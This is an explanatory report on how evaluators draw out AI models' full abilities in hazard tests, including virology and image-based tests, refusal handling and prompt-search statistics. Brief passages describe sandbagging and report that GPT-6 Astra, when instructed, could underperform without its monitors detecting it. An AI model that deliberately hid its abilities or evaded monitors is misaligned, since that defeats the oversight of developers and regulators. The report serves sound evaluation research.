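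Redwood Research points out that sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, has drawbacks for the model. Poor results on only a few tasks stand out against its other scores, while poor results on many tasks are likely to disappear as developers train the model to be useful. Unusually low scores are harder to notice when evaluators have little idea what to expect. The main direct way to check for sandbagging is to train the model further on the tested task.

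### Whether a test can set an upper limit

*E* contains more wordings and tools than anyone can try, so the best score evaluators find is only a lower bound on *C*. According to Barnett and Thiergart, more thorough testing cannot turn it into an upper bound, because no principled method shows whether evaluators have reached a model's best performance. Further training, better tools or a new way of interacting with the model could let it succeed where it had failed. A model that falls just short on several parts of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material in the prompt. They conclude that a failed test alone is not strong evidence that the model lacks the capability.

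Naptime is their main example, but CyberSecEval 2's prompt left no room for reasoning, and avoiding that error doesn't require a new discovery. A smaller experiment by Glazunov and Brand supports the argument better. They are security experts who had set out to get the best from these models, but their Naptime prompt, like the original, did not tell the models to look for a vulnerability. When they added one sentence that did, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 tries rose from 0.26 to 0.72, so their first prompt had shown less than half of what the model could do.

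Evaluators can respond by claiming less. They may not need to know the most that anyone could ever do with a model, only the most that a particular attacker could do. If the attacker's options *A* are all in *E*, and the attacker's budget *b* is no larger than *B*, then

C(*M*, *T*; *A*, *b*) ≤ C(*M*, *T*; *E*, *B*)

Redwood Research calls the corresponding method human-bounding elicitation. A team of testers plays the role of the attackers, and its results are an upper bound on what the attackers could elicit if the team has more labor and skill than the attackers. For example, a hundred full-time contractors are probably more numerous and individually more skilled than the likely lone terrorists. Testers and attackers can both use better techniques once they are published, so the developer has to repeat the test from time to time.

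Barnett and Thiergart accept that this can work in principle for human misuse, but they consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out a model's full abilities. They add that evaluators may need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, and that these advantages disappear if someone steals the weights.

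The inequality also compares two true maximums, while evaluators know only the best score they have found. If the true maximum is at most δ points higher, the attacker's score is at most

best score found + δ

Suppose a score of 60% would be dangerous and the evaluators reach 35%. The model is below the threshold for this attacker as long as δ is under 25 points. METR suggests that evaluators can roughly estimate δ by asking a second team to improve on the first team's score. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues for a large margin because advances in scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, could make a model more dangerous after its release. On CyberSecEval 2's buffer overflow tests, Naptime would have exceeded any margin below 0.66.

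This kind of bound is most convincing when the attackers are amateurs and the model's weights are secure. Evaluators may not be able to elicit as much from a model as a government, which could have its own secret collection of software vulnerabilities to train it on. If the weights are public, attackers can use every technique that anyone later invents, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. For any attacker, a low score on *T* is reassuring only if *T* is similar enough to the real task.

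### How much elicitation is enough

Evaluators still have to decide when to stop trying to improve a model's score. Google DeepMind's paper compares their effort with that of a motivated bad actor. It considers requiring evaluators to make more effort than the bad actor would, but calls this probably too conservative and a poor use of time. There is always some way to improve a model's score, so the paper leaves open how much effort is right.

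Goemans and colleagues also set the level of elicitation by the attacker's skill. Limited elicitation is enough for unsophisticated attackers, but for the most capable they require state-of-the-art elicitation, which includes tools, scaffolding and further training as well as better prompts. They say evaluators should keep improving these methods on practice tasks until no easily fixable failures remain and further work brings little gain, and that independent reviewers should then see the records.

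METR's guidelines depend more on why the model fails than on who the attacker is. METR calls easily fixable failures "spurious". These include refusals, software bugs and answers in the wrong format. Evaluators correct them even during the final test, or count the run as a success. METR calls failures with no obvious fix "real", such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept. Evaluators try to reduce these on practice tasks but don't correct them in the final test. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

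In its *autonomy evals guide*, METR hopes that a small, experienced team can complete this procedure within a month. It warns that evaluators may err in either direction, by missing an easy fix or by excusing a real failure. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses, and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them when it published them. It lists better use of visual input among the features that better test setups should have.

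The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art, minimizes under-elicitation and deception by the model, and matches both the abilities of likely attackers and the expected use of the model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code allows lighter tests that need not meet this standard during development. More generally, it accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a risk.

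These standards could lead to different decisions about the same test. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can help a beginner use a photograph to work out why a laboratory culture failed. Goemans and colleagues might accept a good prompt and a few simple tools, because the attacker is a beginner. METR would expect the evaluator to fix every failure that is easy to fix, and the Code would normally require state-of-the-art methods regardless of the attacker's skill. A standard tied to the attacker saves work, but the evaluator has to know who will use the model, and a beginner can download a tool that an expert built.

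Outside evaluators often lack the time and access to meet any of these standards. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's procedure would take a month. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest lets evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and the highest gives them full access, including the ability to train the model further. They expect evaluators to miss fewer capabilities at the higher levels. They read the Code's state of the art as corresponding to the middle level, which includes some access to the model's internal states.

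### How rarely papers state their elicitation

Readers can judge a claim about capability only if they know how the model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) checked how often papers report this. It identified 18,574 papers from 2022 to 2026 that test language models, mostly on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, and could analyze the full text of about a quarter of them. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) reported every setting that applied to their main model.

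Papers report some settings much more often than others. Of the full texts, 71.9% described the prompting strategy. Among papers whose main model could reason before answering, 21.2% stated in the full text whether reasoning was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Among papers on models that could use tools, only 5.6% reported whether the model had any. The share of papers with complete descriptions has risen slowly, from 0.60% in 2023 to 3.00% in the first months of 2026.

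Abstracts also tend to leave out the limits of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested. A reader could then mistake a weak result from one old model with reasoning turned off for a fact about all current systems. However, the audit found no evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did.

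A language model extracted the audit's data from the papers. The audit covers language models in general, so the rates for tests with images could differ. It records only what authors reported about their tests, and a setting they left out may have been a good one. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests to see which results would change under different settings.

They estimate how much poor settings could lower scores on SWE-Bench-Verified, a test of repairing software. Starting from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, they apply nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and no tools, and arrive at 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps use results measured on this benchmark, and several steps, including those three, also switch to a different model. The 71-point drop is not an elicitation gap as defined here, because an elicitation gap compares scores of the same model.

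## Whether image-based hazard tests understate what models can do

There is a simple argument that hazard tests with images score models too low:

1. A VLM's answers about an image depend on the formulation.
2. Hazard tests use only a few formulations.
3. Developers use the results to judge what a determined user could obtain, and such a user can try many formulations.
4. Hazard tests can therefore record less than that user would get.

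The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is weak, because "can" covers a gap of half a point as well as one of 30 points. A gap affects a decision about safeguards only if it hides that a model has crossed the threshold for them. If the usual prompts already bring a model close to its best performance, or if it already crosses the threshold with those prompts, better wording would not change the decision.

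### How people learned that o3 could locate photographs

In April 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released o3, the writer Kelsey Piper noticed that it could often identify a photograph's location. From a picture of an ordinary beach, it correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

Piper had built up a long prompt for the task. Whenever o3 got a picture wrong, she asked it how it could have avoided the mistake and added the answer to the prompt. The Astral Codex Ten post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* reprints it. The prompt tells the model to list only what it can see, sort clues such as vegetation, architecture and the side of the road people drive on, draw up five candidate regions, and then look for reasons to reject its favorite. Piper said the prompt significantly improved o3's performance.

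The blog's author tried the prompt on six pictures, five of them unpublished personal photographs. o3 correctly placed a pile of rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal and came within about 110 miles of a featureless plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico. It guessed Minnesota for a house in Michigan, and it was also wrong about a dorm room, a patch of grass and a stretch of brown river. These trials gave good evidence that o3 could locate photographs, but no evidence that the prompt was responsible, because the author never tried a plain prompt on the same pictures.

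The author also mirrored every picture to make it harder to match with Google Street View. This may have made the task harder, because mirroring reverses writing and switches the side of the road that traffic drives on, and the prompt told o3 to use both as clues. When the author ran the river picture again and added that it dated from 2008, the correct river, the Mekong, rose from o3's fourth guess to its first. However, this prompt contained a new fact about the picture as well as different wording.

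There was already some evidence that a plain prompt was enough. Sam Patterson, an expert at GeoGuessr, a Street View location-guessing game, had narrowly lost to o3 without giving it Piper's prompt.

A year later, Goedecke ran a proper comparison in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026). He tested o3 on 200 public photographs, once with a plain request and once with Piper's prompt. This took him about six hours and cost about $15.

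| Result on 200 photographs | Plain prompt | Elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Median error | 83.2 km | 102.3 km |
| Mean error | 440.7 km | 481.9 km |
| Guesses within 25 km | 58 | 59 |
| Guesses within 100 km | 109 | 99 |
| Guesses within 500 km | 176 | 172 |

Goedecke concludes that the plain prompt did better on average, but the difference is too small to show that the elaborate prompt did any harm. It produced ten fewer guesses within 100 km, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the two runs had used separate samples of photographs, the standard error of this difference would be

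√(0.545 × 0.455 / 200 + 0.495 × 0.505 / 200) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points. The true effect could then plausibly be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 5. Using the same photographs in both runs makes the comparison more precise, but not necessarily by enough. A difference of ten would be statistically significant only if no more than 20 photographs changed from one side of the 100 km line to the other. The experiment therefore makes a large benefit unlikely and leaves room for a small one.

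The elaborate prompt was about ten times as long as the plain one, yet o3 reasoned for only about one second longer on average. OpenAI had trained o3 to work through a problem before answering, so the prompt's instructions may mostly have described what it already did.

Goedecke also ran two newer models with the plain prompt. GPT-5.4 made 74 guesses within 100 km and GPT-5.5 made 77, compared with 109 for o3. The gap between o3 and GPT-5.5 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Goedecke concludes that o3's ability did not carry over to its successors. But he tried only one formulation on them, so they may have the ability but need a different setup, such as another image size, to use it.

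### Failing to ask and asking badly

In the o3 episode, nobody noticed for two weeks how good the model was at locating photographs, because nobody had asked it to locate enough of them. The wording of the prompt had little to do with the delay, since a plain question worked about as well as an elaborate one once people asked. In terms of the definition of capability, the test *T* was missing, not a better formulation in the set *E*.

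Rewording existing questions cannot reveal an ability that none of them covers. To avoid a surprise like o3's, evaluators have to think of more tasks and repeat the tests on each new model, since Goedecke's results suggest that an ability can weaken from one model to the next.

An ambiguous prompt creates a different problem. If a user asks "What can you tell me about this photo?", a model might describe the sand and the waves without guessing where the beach is. If the user asks "Where is this?", it might name the beach. This is a difference in propensity, because the wording changed whether the model tried to locate the photo. An evaluator who counted every missing location as a failure would find that wording had a large effect, and could mistake this for a change in the model's ability. A test of how wording affects a model's ability to locate photos must therefore use only prompts that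 make clear the user wants a location.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Locating photographs has no official danger threshold, but the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a test of laboratory skills, does. The VCT comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Its 322 questions cover practical virology lab work, especially finding out why an experiment went wrong.

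OpenAI uses a set of 350 such questions from SecureBio and describes their format in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on how it tested the model. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

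This rule makes guessing almost useless. With four statements there are 2⁴ = 16 possible selections, so a random guess is right about 6% of the time. With ten statements there are 1,024, and the chance falls to about 0.1%.

The rule also magnifies small improvements. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, its expected score on questions with *n* statements is

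score = *q*^*n*

With seven statements, a *q* of 92% gives a score of 56%. If better wording corrected one in ten of the model's mistakes, *q* would rise to 92.8% and the score to 59%. A gain of less than one point on single statements would therefore add more than three points to the test score. Mistakes on real questions are not independent, so this is only a rough guide.

SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, who scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI estimates that an expert at the 80th percentile would score about 31%, and uses this figure as its warning threshold for models. The table shows SecureBio's results for OpenAI's recent models. The score for GPT-6 Astra is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the latest score is from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

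| Model | Month of test or report | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 53.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | about 61% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is close to GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of SecureBio's chart. Even GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test, although experts often answered only some of the questions.

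### What the reports disclose about the setup

SecureBio ran the test on GPT-5.5 at least ten times, using the highest reasoning setting. Its account of the VCT result does not give the prompt wording, the order of image and text, or the image size, and it does not compare formulations.

SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. The 0.3 can only describe how much the average varies when the same questions are repeated. If we treat the 322 questions as a sample of all the questions that virologists might have written, the standard error is

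√(0.52 × 0.48 / 322) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. Neither figure includes the effect of wording, since a model can fail a question in all ten runs and still answer it correctly when someone words it differently.

SecureBio also charts results for the questions without images separately from those for the full test, which helps show where a problem with images could affect the score. If half the questions had images, a formulation that added 8 points on those questions would add only 4 points to the total. Running the image questions without their images would show how many of them require the picture, but neither SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5 nor the virology section of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card includes such a test.

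The reports are also less clear about tools for this test than for others. SecureBio lists Python and web search among the tools for its tests of long computer tasks, but mentions no tools in its description of the VCT. A zoom tool greatly improved the scores of most of the open models on ViRA-Bench, where the relevant objects are tiny. Laboratory photographs may be much easier to read, so zooming could help far less on the VCT.

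In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI shows how scores change with reasoning effort. It says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but not which it used on the virology questions. It describes the results as a lower bound because other prompts, further training or longer runs could bring out more. A month later, describing an updated version, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get "an upper bound". The two descriptions are compatible only if this means an upper bound across reasoning settings.

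OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from GPT-6.2 Astra, and SecureBio chose its own methods. SecureBio received access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on November 13. This left little time to try different wordings of the questions, because SecureBio also had to run several other benchmarks and manual assessments on more than one version of the model.

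Some published scores allow a rough comparison between setups. OpenAI measured 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2 points more than SecureBio did. Four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards scored between about 59% and 62%. SecureBio has revised the test to make it harder to answer through shortcuts. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.7% on the revised test, almost the same as on the original, and GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two tests were also about equal.

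This stability is mildly reassuring, but none of these comparisons isolates the effect of wording. OpenAI and SecureBio used different numbers of questions, and SecureBio's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is the best from several versions of the model. All the setups could also share a weakness, such as images that are too small, in which case their scores would be similar but all too low.

### How much formulation affects the strongest models

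There is still little evidence on how much wording affects the leading models of late 2026, but a November test using scientific images shows how much their answers vary even when the wording stays the same.

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) covers 161 tasks, such as reading a protein's approximate weight from a picture of a gel. Each model attempted every task three times and could run code and inspect the images. GPT-6 Astra and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved about three quarters of the tasks at least once, but GPT-6 Astra solved only 63% in all three attempts, and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 45%.

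GPT-6 Astra's results therefore changed between identical attempts on about 12% of the tasks. It solved each of these once or twice in three attempts, so its average score must be between about 67% and 71%. Kimi's average must be between about 55% and 65%. A researcher who compared two wordings with one attempt each would see many answers change even if the wording had no effect. To measure the effect of wording, the researcher has to try each wording several times and check whether answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

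Whether a test should count a model's best attempt or its average depends on how easily a user could check the answers. OpenAI scores one test of software exploits by combining what a model achieved in five attempts, which makes sense because exploits are quick to check. Laboratory advice takes much longer to check, so an average over repeated attempts is a better measure for the VCT.

The attempts at the gel task also suggest that a good model needs little guidance. GPT-6 Astra opened the picture, enlarged it four times and gave the correct range in six steps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached the same answer in 18 steps by measuring pixels and calculating the weight. Grok 4.7 took 27 steps and looked at 20 views but gave a wrong answer, apparently because it read the position of a printed label instead of the faint protein spot. Across all the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool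 calls as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only 60%, against 59%. A prompt that simply tells a model to inspect an image more thoroughly may therefore add little.

Image size can matter more, as it did for GPT-6-Luna on ViRA-Bench. Luna is a smaller model than Astra and the benchmark is about tiny objects, so this result may not hold for the strongest models on laboratory images. Together with the o3 comparison, it suggests that evaluators with limited time should test image sizes and tools before writing longer instructions.

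### Refusals that look like inability

A model can also score poorly because it refuses to answer. One example comes from a separate text test, which has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing and a warning threshold of 80%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 scored 65% if refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% if they counted as correct.

The difference implies that GPT-5.4 declined or only partly answered about 18.8% of the questions. Excluding those, its score is 65 / (100 − 18.8), or 80.0%.

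| Treatment of refusals | GPT-5.4's score | Position relative to the 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 65.0% | below |
| Leave out | 80.0% | at the threshold |
| Count as correct | 83.8% | above |

The same answers can thus put the model below, at or above the threshold. OpenAI publishes both the original score and one that counts refusals as correct, to avoid underestimating the model.

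SecureBio leaves refusals out of its corrected scores. This works well if a model refuses few questions or if the refused questions are about as difficult as the others. Otherwise the corrected score may be too high or too low. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the rest right, then its score with full cooperation would be somewhere between

(1 − *r*)*a* and (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*

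GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the questions on another SecureBio test and had a corrected score, which leaves out refusals, of at least about 65%. If the corrected score was 65%, the model could have scored anywhere from 42% to 77% had it answered every question. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the same test, so its high corrected score covers less than a tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the VCT, so its score there does not have this problem.

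Developers can avoid most of the uncertainty by testing a version of the model without safeguards. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, such a version set a record on a hazardous computer-based task, while the version intended for release refused it outright.

Refusal rates can also change quickly during testing. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its external filters turned off refused 2.1% of requests on the same task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. A version without safeguards scored 69.8%. If SecureBio had counted refusals as failures, the updated version would have appeared to have lost the ability completely.

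Refusals are not always easy to identify. On one task, the GPT-5.5 version refused fully or partly in 23% of attempts, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. Scoring these attempts as zero understates what the model did, and excluding them discards some of the evidence.

The wording of a request can also affect a model's propensity to refuse it, as SecureBio found in its conversations with GPT-5.5. Researchers who compare wordings of hazardous questions should report refusals separately from wrong answers, because a new wording might raise the score only by reducing refusals.

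Removing the safeguards does not always raise a score. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 on a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, while a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35. On another prediction test, the version trained not to refuse scored slightly higher, 0.45 against 0.42. The training that removes refusals may slightly change other abilities, and some of these differences may be noise. OpenAI reports the higher of the two results for the protein test, which is consistent with trying to measure the most the model can do.

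A model could also deliberately answer badly without refusing. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests and avoid detection, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. Because the model was following instructions, this is evidence that it can hide its abilities, but not that it did so on the VCT.

### What a user would actually obtain

The argument assumes that a hazard test should measure what a determined user could obtain, but users differ in what they know. OpenAI's "High" level for biological risk depends on whether a model can meaningfully help novices. Experts wrote the VCT's questions, and they chose the relevant details, supplied a suitable image and listed the statements to judge. A novice would have to decide what to photograph, describe the problem without knowing which details matter, and work out whether the reply was good.

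A VCT score can therefore understate what the model can do and still overstate how much it would help a novice. Better wording would correct only the first error. Researchers would have to watch novices use the model to estimate the second, and OpenAI refers to laboratory studies of this kind as further evidence.

Open-ended questions are closer to real use, where the user does not supply the possible answers. OpenAI therefore converted 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones, which it notes makes the test harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5%, below the threshold of 54%. This result is still informative because experts answered the questions for comparison. But a different format might have produced a different score, and the card does not report one for the multiple-choice version.

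OpenAI also had two experts in pandemic science test a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, using "minimal and open-ended" questions to simulate an adversary without specialized knowledge. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model was weak at coming up with new threats in "our tests". The account does not mention images. The experts were right to limit their claim to their own tests, since simple prompts suit a question about novices but give a poor estimate of what a specialist could elicit.

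### Whether the error could cross a threshold

Whether a gap of 10 points matters depends on how close the model's score is to the threshold. The table compares some scores with OpenAI's thresholds. Refusals count as wrong in the scores for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4.

| Test | Model | Score | Threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.5% | 31% | +24.5 |
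| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | GPT-6 Astra | 48.4% | 36.4% | +12.0 |
| Open-ended questions on published protocols | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 54% | −10.5 |
| Knowledge that is hard to find in writing | GPT-5.4 | 65.0% | 80% | −15.0 |

Better wording of the virology questions could only move GPT-5.6 Sol further above the threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of about 61% on SecureBio's version is almost twice the threshold. OpenAI's classification would stay the same even if the true maximum score were 80%.

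A gain of 10.5 points would put GPT-5.6 Sol over the threshold for open-ended protocol questions, and wording has had effects that large in other models. But OpenAI had already classified GPT-5.6 as "High" in biological and chemical risk because it passed the thresholds on the other three tests for that level. Using several tests protects the classification from an error in any one of them, as long as they do not all share the same flaw.

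The next level, "Critical", covers helping experts create new threats and work that a model could complete without human intervention. GPT-6 Astra missed the thresholds on all four of OpenAI's tests for this level, so an underestimate could matter there. However, the tests use biological sequences and laboratory measurements rather than pictures, so the evidence about image tokens and the order of image and question does not directly apply to them. Evaluators still need to look for better setups for these tests.

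The formulation of the questions could change the result of the virology test for models that score just below the 31% threshold, which are more likely to be small or older models than leading ones. In the simple calculation with seven statements per question, a model that judges 83% of the statements correctly scores 27%. If a better formulation corrected one in ten of its mistakes, its score would rise to 31% and cross the threshold.

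## How evaluators can search over ways of asking

If a model scores just below a danger threshold, evaluators need to know whether a better prompt would put it above. The best score rises through luck alone as they try more prompts, so they can't just report that score. To measure what the model can do, they have to decide in advance what they may try and keep some questions out of the search.

### A procedure in seven steps

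1. Write down which formulations are allowed and how many model calls the search may use. Every formulation must work without the answer key and be something the users of concern could do themselves.
2. Divide the questions into a development set for the search and a held-out set that nobody uses until the end.
3. List the dimensions along which formulations can differ, and pick a few settings for each.
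4. Screen many formulations on a small part of the development set, with the same questions for all of them so that none gets an easier sample.
5. Drop the weakest, test the rest on new development questions, and repeat until a few remain.
6. Name the formulation that will count as the result. Then score it, the other survivors and the ordinary baseline prompt on the held-out set, with a confidence interval for each.
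7. Plot the held-out score of whichever formulation was leading after 10, 20 or 40 attempts, and state the rule that ended the search.

Suppose an evaluator has 48 formulations and 300 development questions. They could test all 48 formulations on 25 questions, the best 12 on another 75, and the best four on the remaining 200. This takes 1,200 + 900 + 800 = 2,900 model calls, compared with 14,400 for testing every formulation on every question. Goedecke paid about four cents per photograph to run o3, and at that price the search would cost around $110.

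Screening formulations on only a few questions sometimes discards the best one. Suppose that, for any two formulations, exactly one is right on 20% of questions. A formulation that is truly 10 percentage points more accurate than all the others then has about an 18% chance of ranking outside the top 12 after 25 questions. Evaluators can limit the damage by keeping at least one formulation for each image size and each order of image and text.

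The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist with similar aims, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025. It calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and a choice of analysis type, and warns against leaks between development and test data. AISI asks researchers to report failed attempts as well as successful ones, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Researchers should also find and fix egregious failures, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. AISI wants the effort to reflect what different attackers could manage, given their technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

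### Dividing a small test

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. It suggests using two to five questions for manual trials, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls these shares a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more.

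On a test with 322 questions, like the VCT, this would leave between 64 and 97 questions for the final score. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be 10 to 12 percentage points, as large as many of the effects the search is meant to find. For a hazard test this small, it is better to search on other questions of the same kind, such as harmless questions about laboratory photographs, and keep the whole test for the final score. However, the best formulation for the practice questions may not be the best one for the test.

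The gain over the baseline prompt is easier to measure than either score, because both prompts face the same questions. If a share *q* of the results changes and the net gain is Δ, the standard error on *n* questions is

√((*q* − Δ²) / *n*)

If two prompts are tested on the same 300 held-out questions, and switching prompts changes whether the answer is correct on 20% of them and raises accuracy by 5 points, the standard error of that gain is 2.6 points. The margin of error is therefore about 5 points. It would be about 8 points if each prompt were tested on a separate set of 300 questions.

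A prompt search doesn't change the model's weights, so the model cannot memorize the development questions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the held-out set is instead there to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the score. Other held-out sets protect against training on the test. For example, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, the US standards institute planned to start testing VLMs on three image-analysis tasks in the summer of 2026, using data that the developers never see.

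Another approach uses each question both to weight prompts and to score them, but never at the same time. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIREN, a method that starts once the search is finished and the shortlist of prompts is fixed. SIREN repeatedly splits a fresh pool of questions in two, uses one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results over all splits. It can repeat this for several search budgets and draw a curve with a confidence band. In tests of eleven open models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions, SIREN changed some conclusions about whether tuning had helped.

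SIREN's default setting is unsuitable for measuring a model's best performance because its result is close to the average score of the shortlisted prompts. It weights each prompt by *e* to the power of its score, with scores between 0 and 1. If one prompt scores 70% and another 60%, their weights are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the result is about 65%. Dividing the scores by 0.02 first would give the better prompt more than 99% of the weight. However, the theory behind the confidence intervals assumes a smooth weighting rule, and it covers simply picking the top-scoring prompt only under an extra condition.

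### Choosing what to vary

The evidence on VLMs suggests some settings to try first.

| Dimension | Settings | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the question | after the image; on both sides; image and question both repeated | Putting the question first cost InternVL2-8B 26 points on MMStar |
| Question format | open-ended; yes/no; multiple choice | Several models attend less to the target in the closed formats |
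| Sub-questions | one question; first read, then decide | Gemma-3-27B read single cards correctly but rarely chose a valid set |
| Earlier questions | none; several about the same picture | Accuracy changed by −12.0 to +6.3 points in four models |
| Image preparation | largest size; 4 megapixels; 1 megapixel; heavily shrunken | GPT-6-Luna scored 29 points higher at 4 megapixels than at its maximum |
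| Tools | none; zoom; code | A zoom tool added 16 to 26 points for four of five open models on ViRA-Bench |
| Thinking budget | lowest; default; highest | GPT-4o gained 13.5 points on MMMU-Pro when it could write out its reasoning |

Every combination of these settings would give 1,296 formulations. Changing one setting at a time from a sensible baseline gives only 14, but misses settings that work well together. Image size and tools interact, since a zoom tool helps most when the first view is small. Evaluators can test those two in all 12 combinations and the other settings one at a time, which gives 20 formulations, few enough to screen in an afternoon.

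If the format varies, evaluators have to correct for guessing before they compare scores. Any sub-questions must come from a general rule, as in the prompt "List what is written on each card, then choose." It is unfair to use sub-questions that someone wrote after seeing the answer.

### Letting a language model write the prompts

In automatic prompt optimization, a language model writes the new wordings instead of a person. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied a simple version in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The loop starts from a one-sentence instruction. In each generation, the model receives the current instruction, a description of the task and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new instructions. The program scores all four on a fixed selection set and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. The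 first runs lasted 20 generations.

The researchers also scored instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used. The first rewrite often helped, and on a task of sorting questions by type, 75% to 100% of first-generation rewrites were real improvements. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they were meant to replace, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by up to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. The loop kept recording gains because it kept whatever scored higher on the selection set. The final selection score exceeded accuracy on the 600 unused questions by 13 to 20 points when the selection set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

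Over whole runs, two stricter rules for accepting a rewrite led to no better instructions than simply keeping the higher scorer. One rule chose the best instruction on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The other was a more elaborate statistical rule. Larger selection sets made the reported scores more accurate, but they produced better instructions only on the sorting task, not on school mathematics.

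More sophisticated optimizers can also overstate their gains. GEPA tests each proposed instruction on a small batch of questions before running it on the full validation set, much as in steps 4 and 5. With 16 validation questions, Hu and Tang found that validation scores overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for another optimizer, MIPROv2. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

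An optimizer can also raise a score without improving the model's reasoning. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examined a very successful prompt for Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles. Prompts that effectively banned the answer "unknown" did better than a more accurate instruction, because the model otherwise tended to stop reasoning early and answer "unknown". This gain still counts towards capability, since the model could reach the right answer, but it reflects a change in what the model reports more than in how it solves the puzzles.

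All these tests used text. Gavrikov and colleagues applied the same idea to VLMs when they searched for prompts favoring texture or shape, and they scored the prompts on the same pictures they had used in the search. The eight vectors that Fan and colleagues trained are also a kind of optimized prompt, though a person could not read or type them. If evaluators apply the loop to hazard tests with images, the model that rewrites the instruction should receive the pictures as well as the failed questions. Without the pictures, it cannot distinguish failures caused by the instruction from failures caused by the image.

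### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose an evaluator tries 61 templates, the number Ismithdeen and colleagues used, on 300 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every template. Each template's score then has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.9 points. The highest of 61 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the best template will score about 2.33 × 2.9 = 6.7 points too high.

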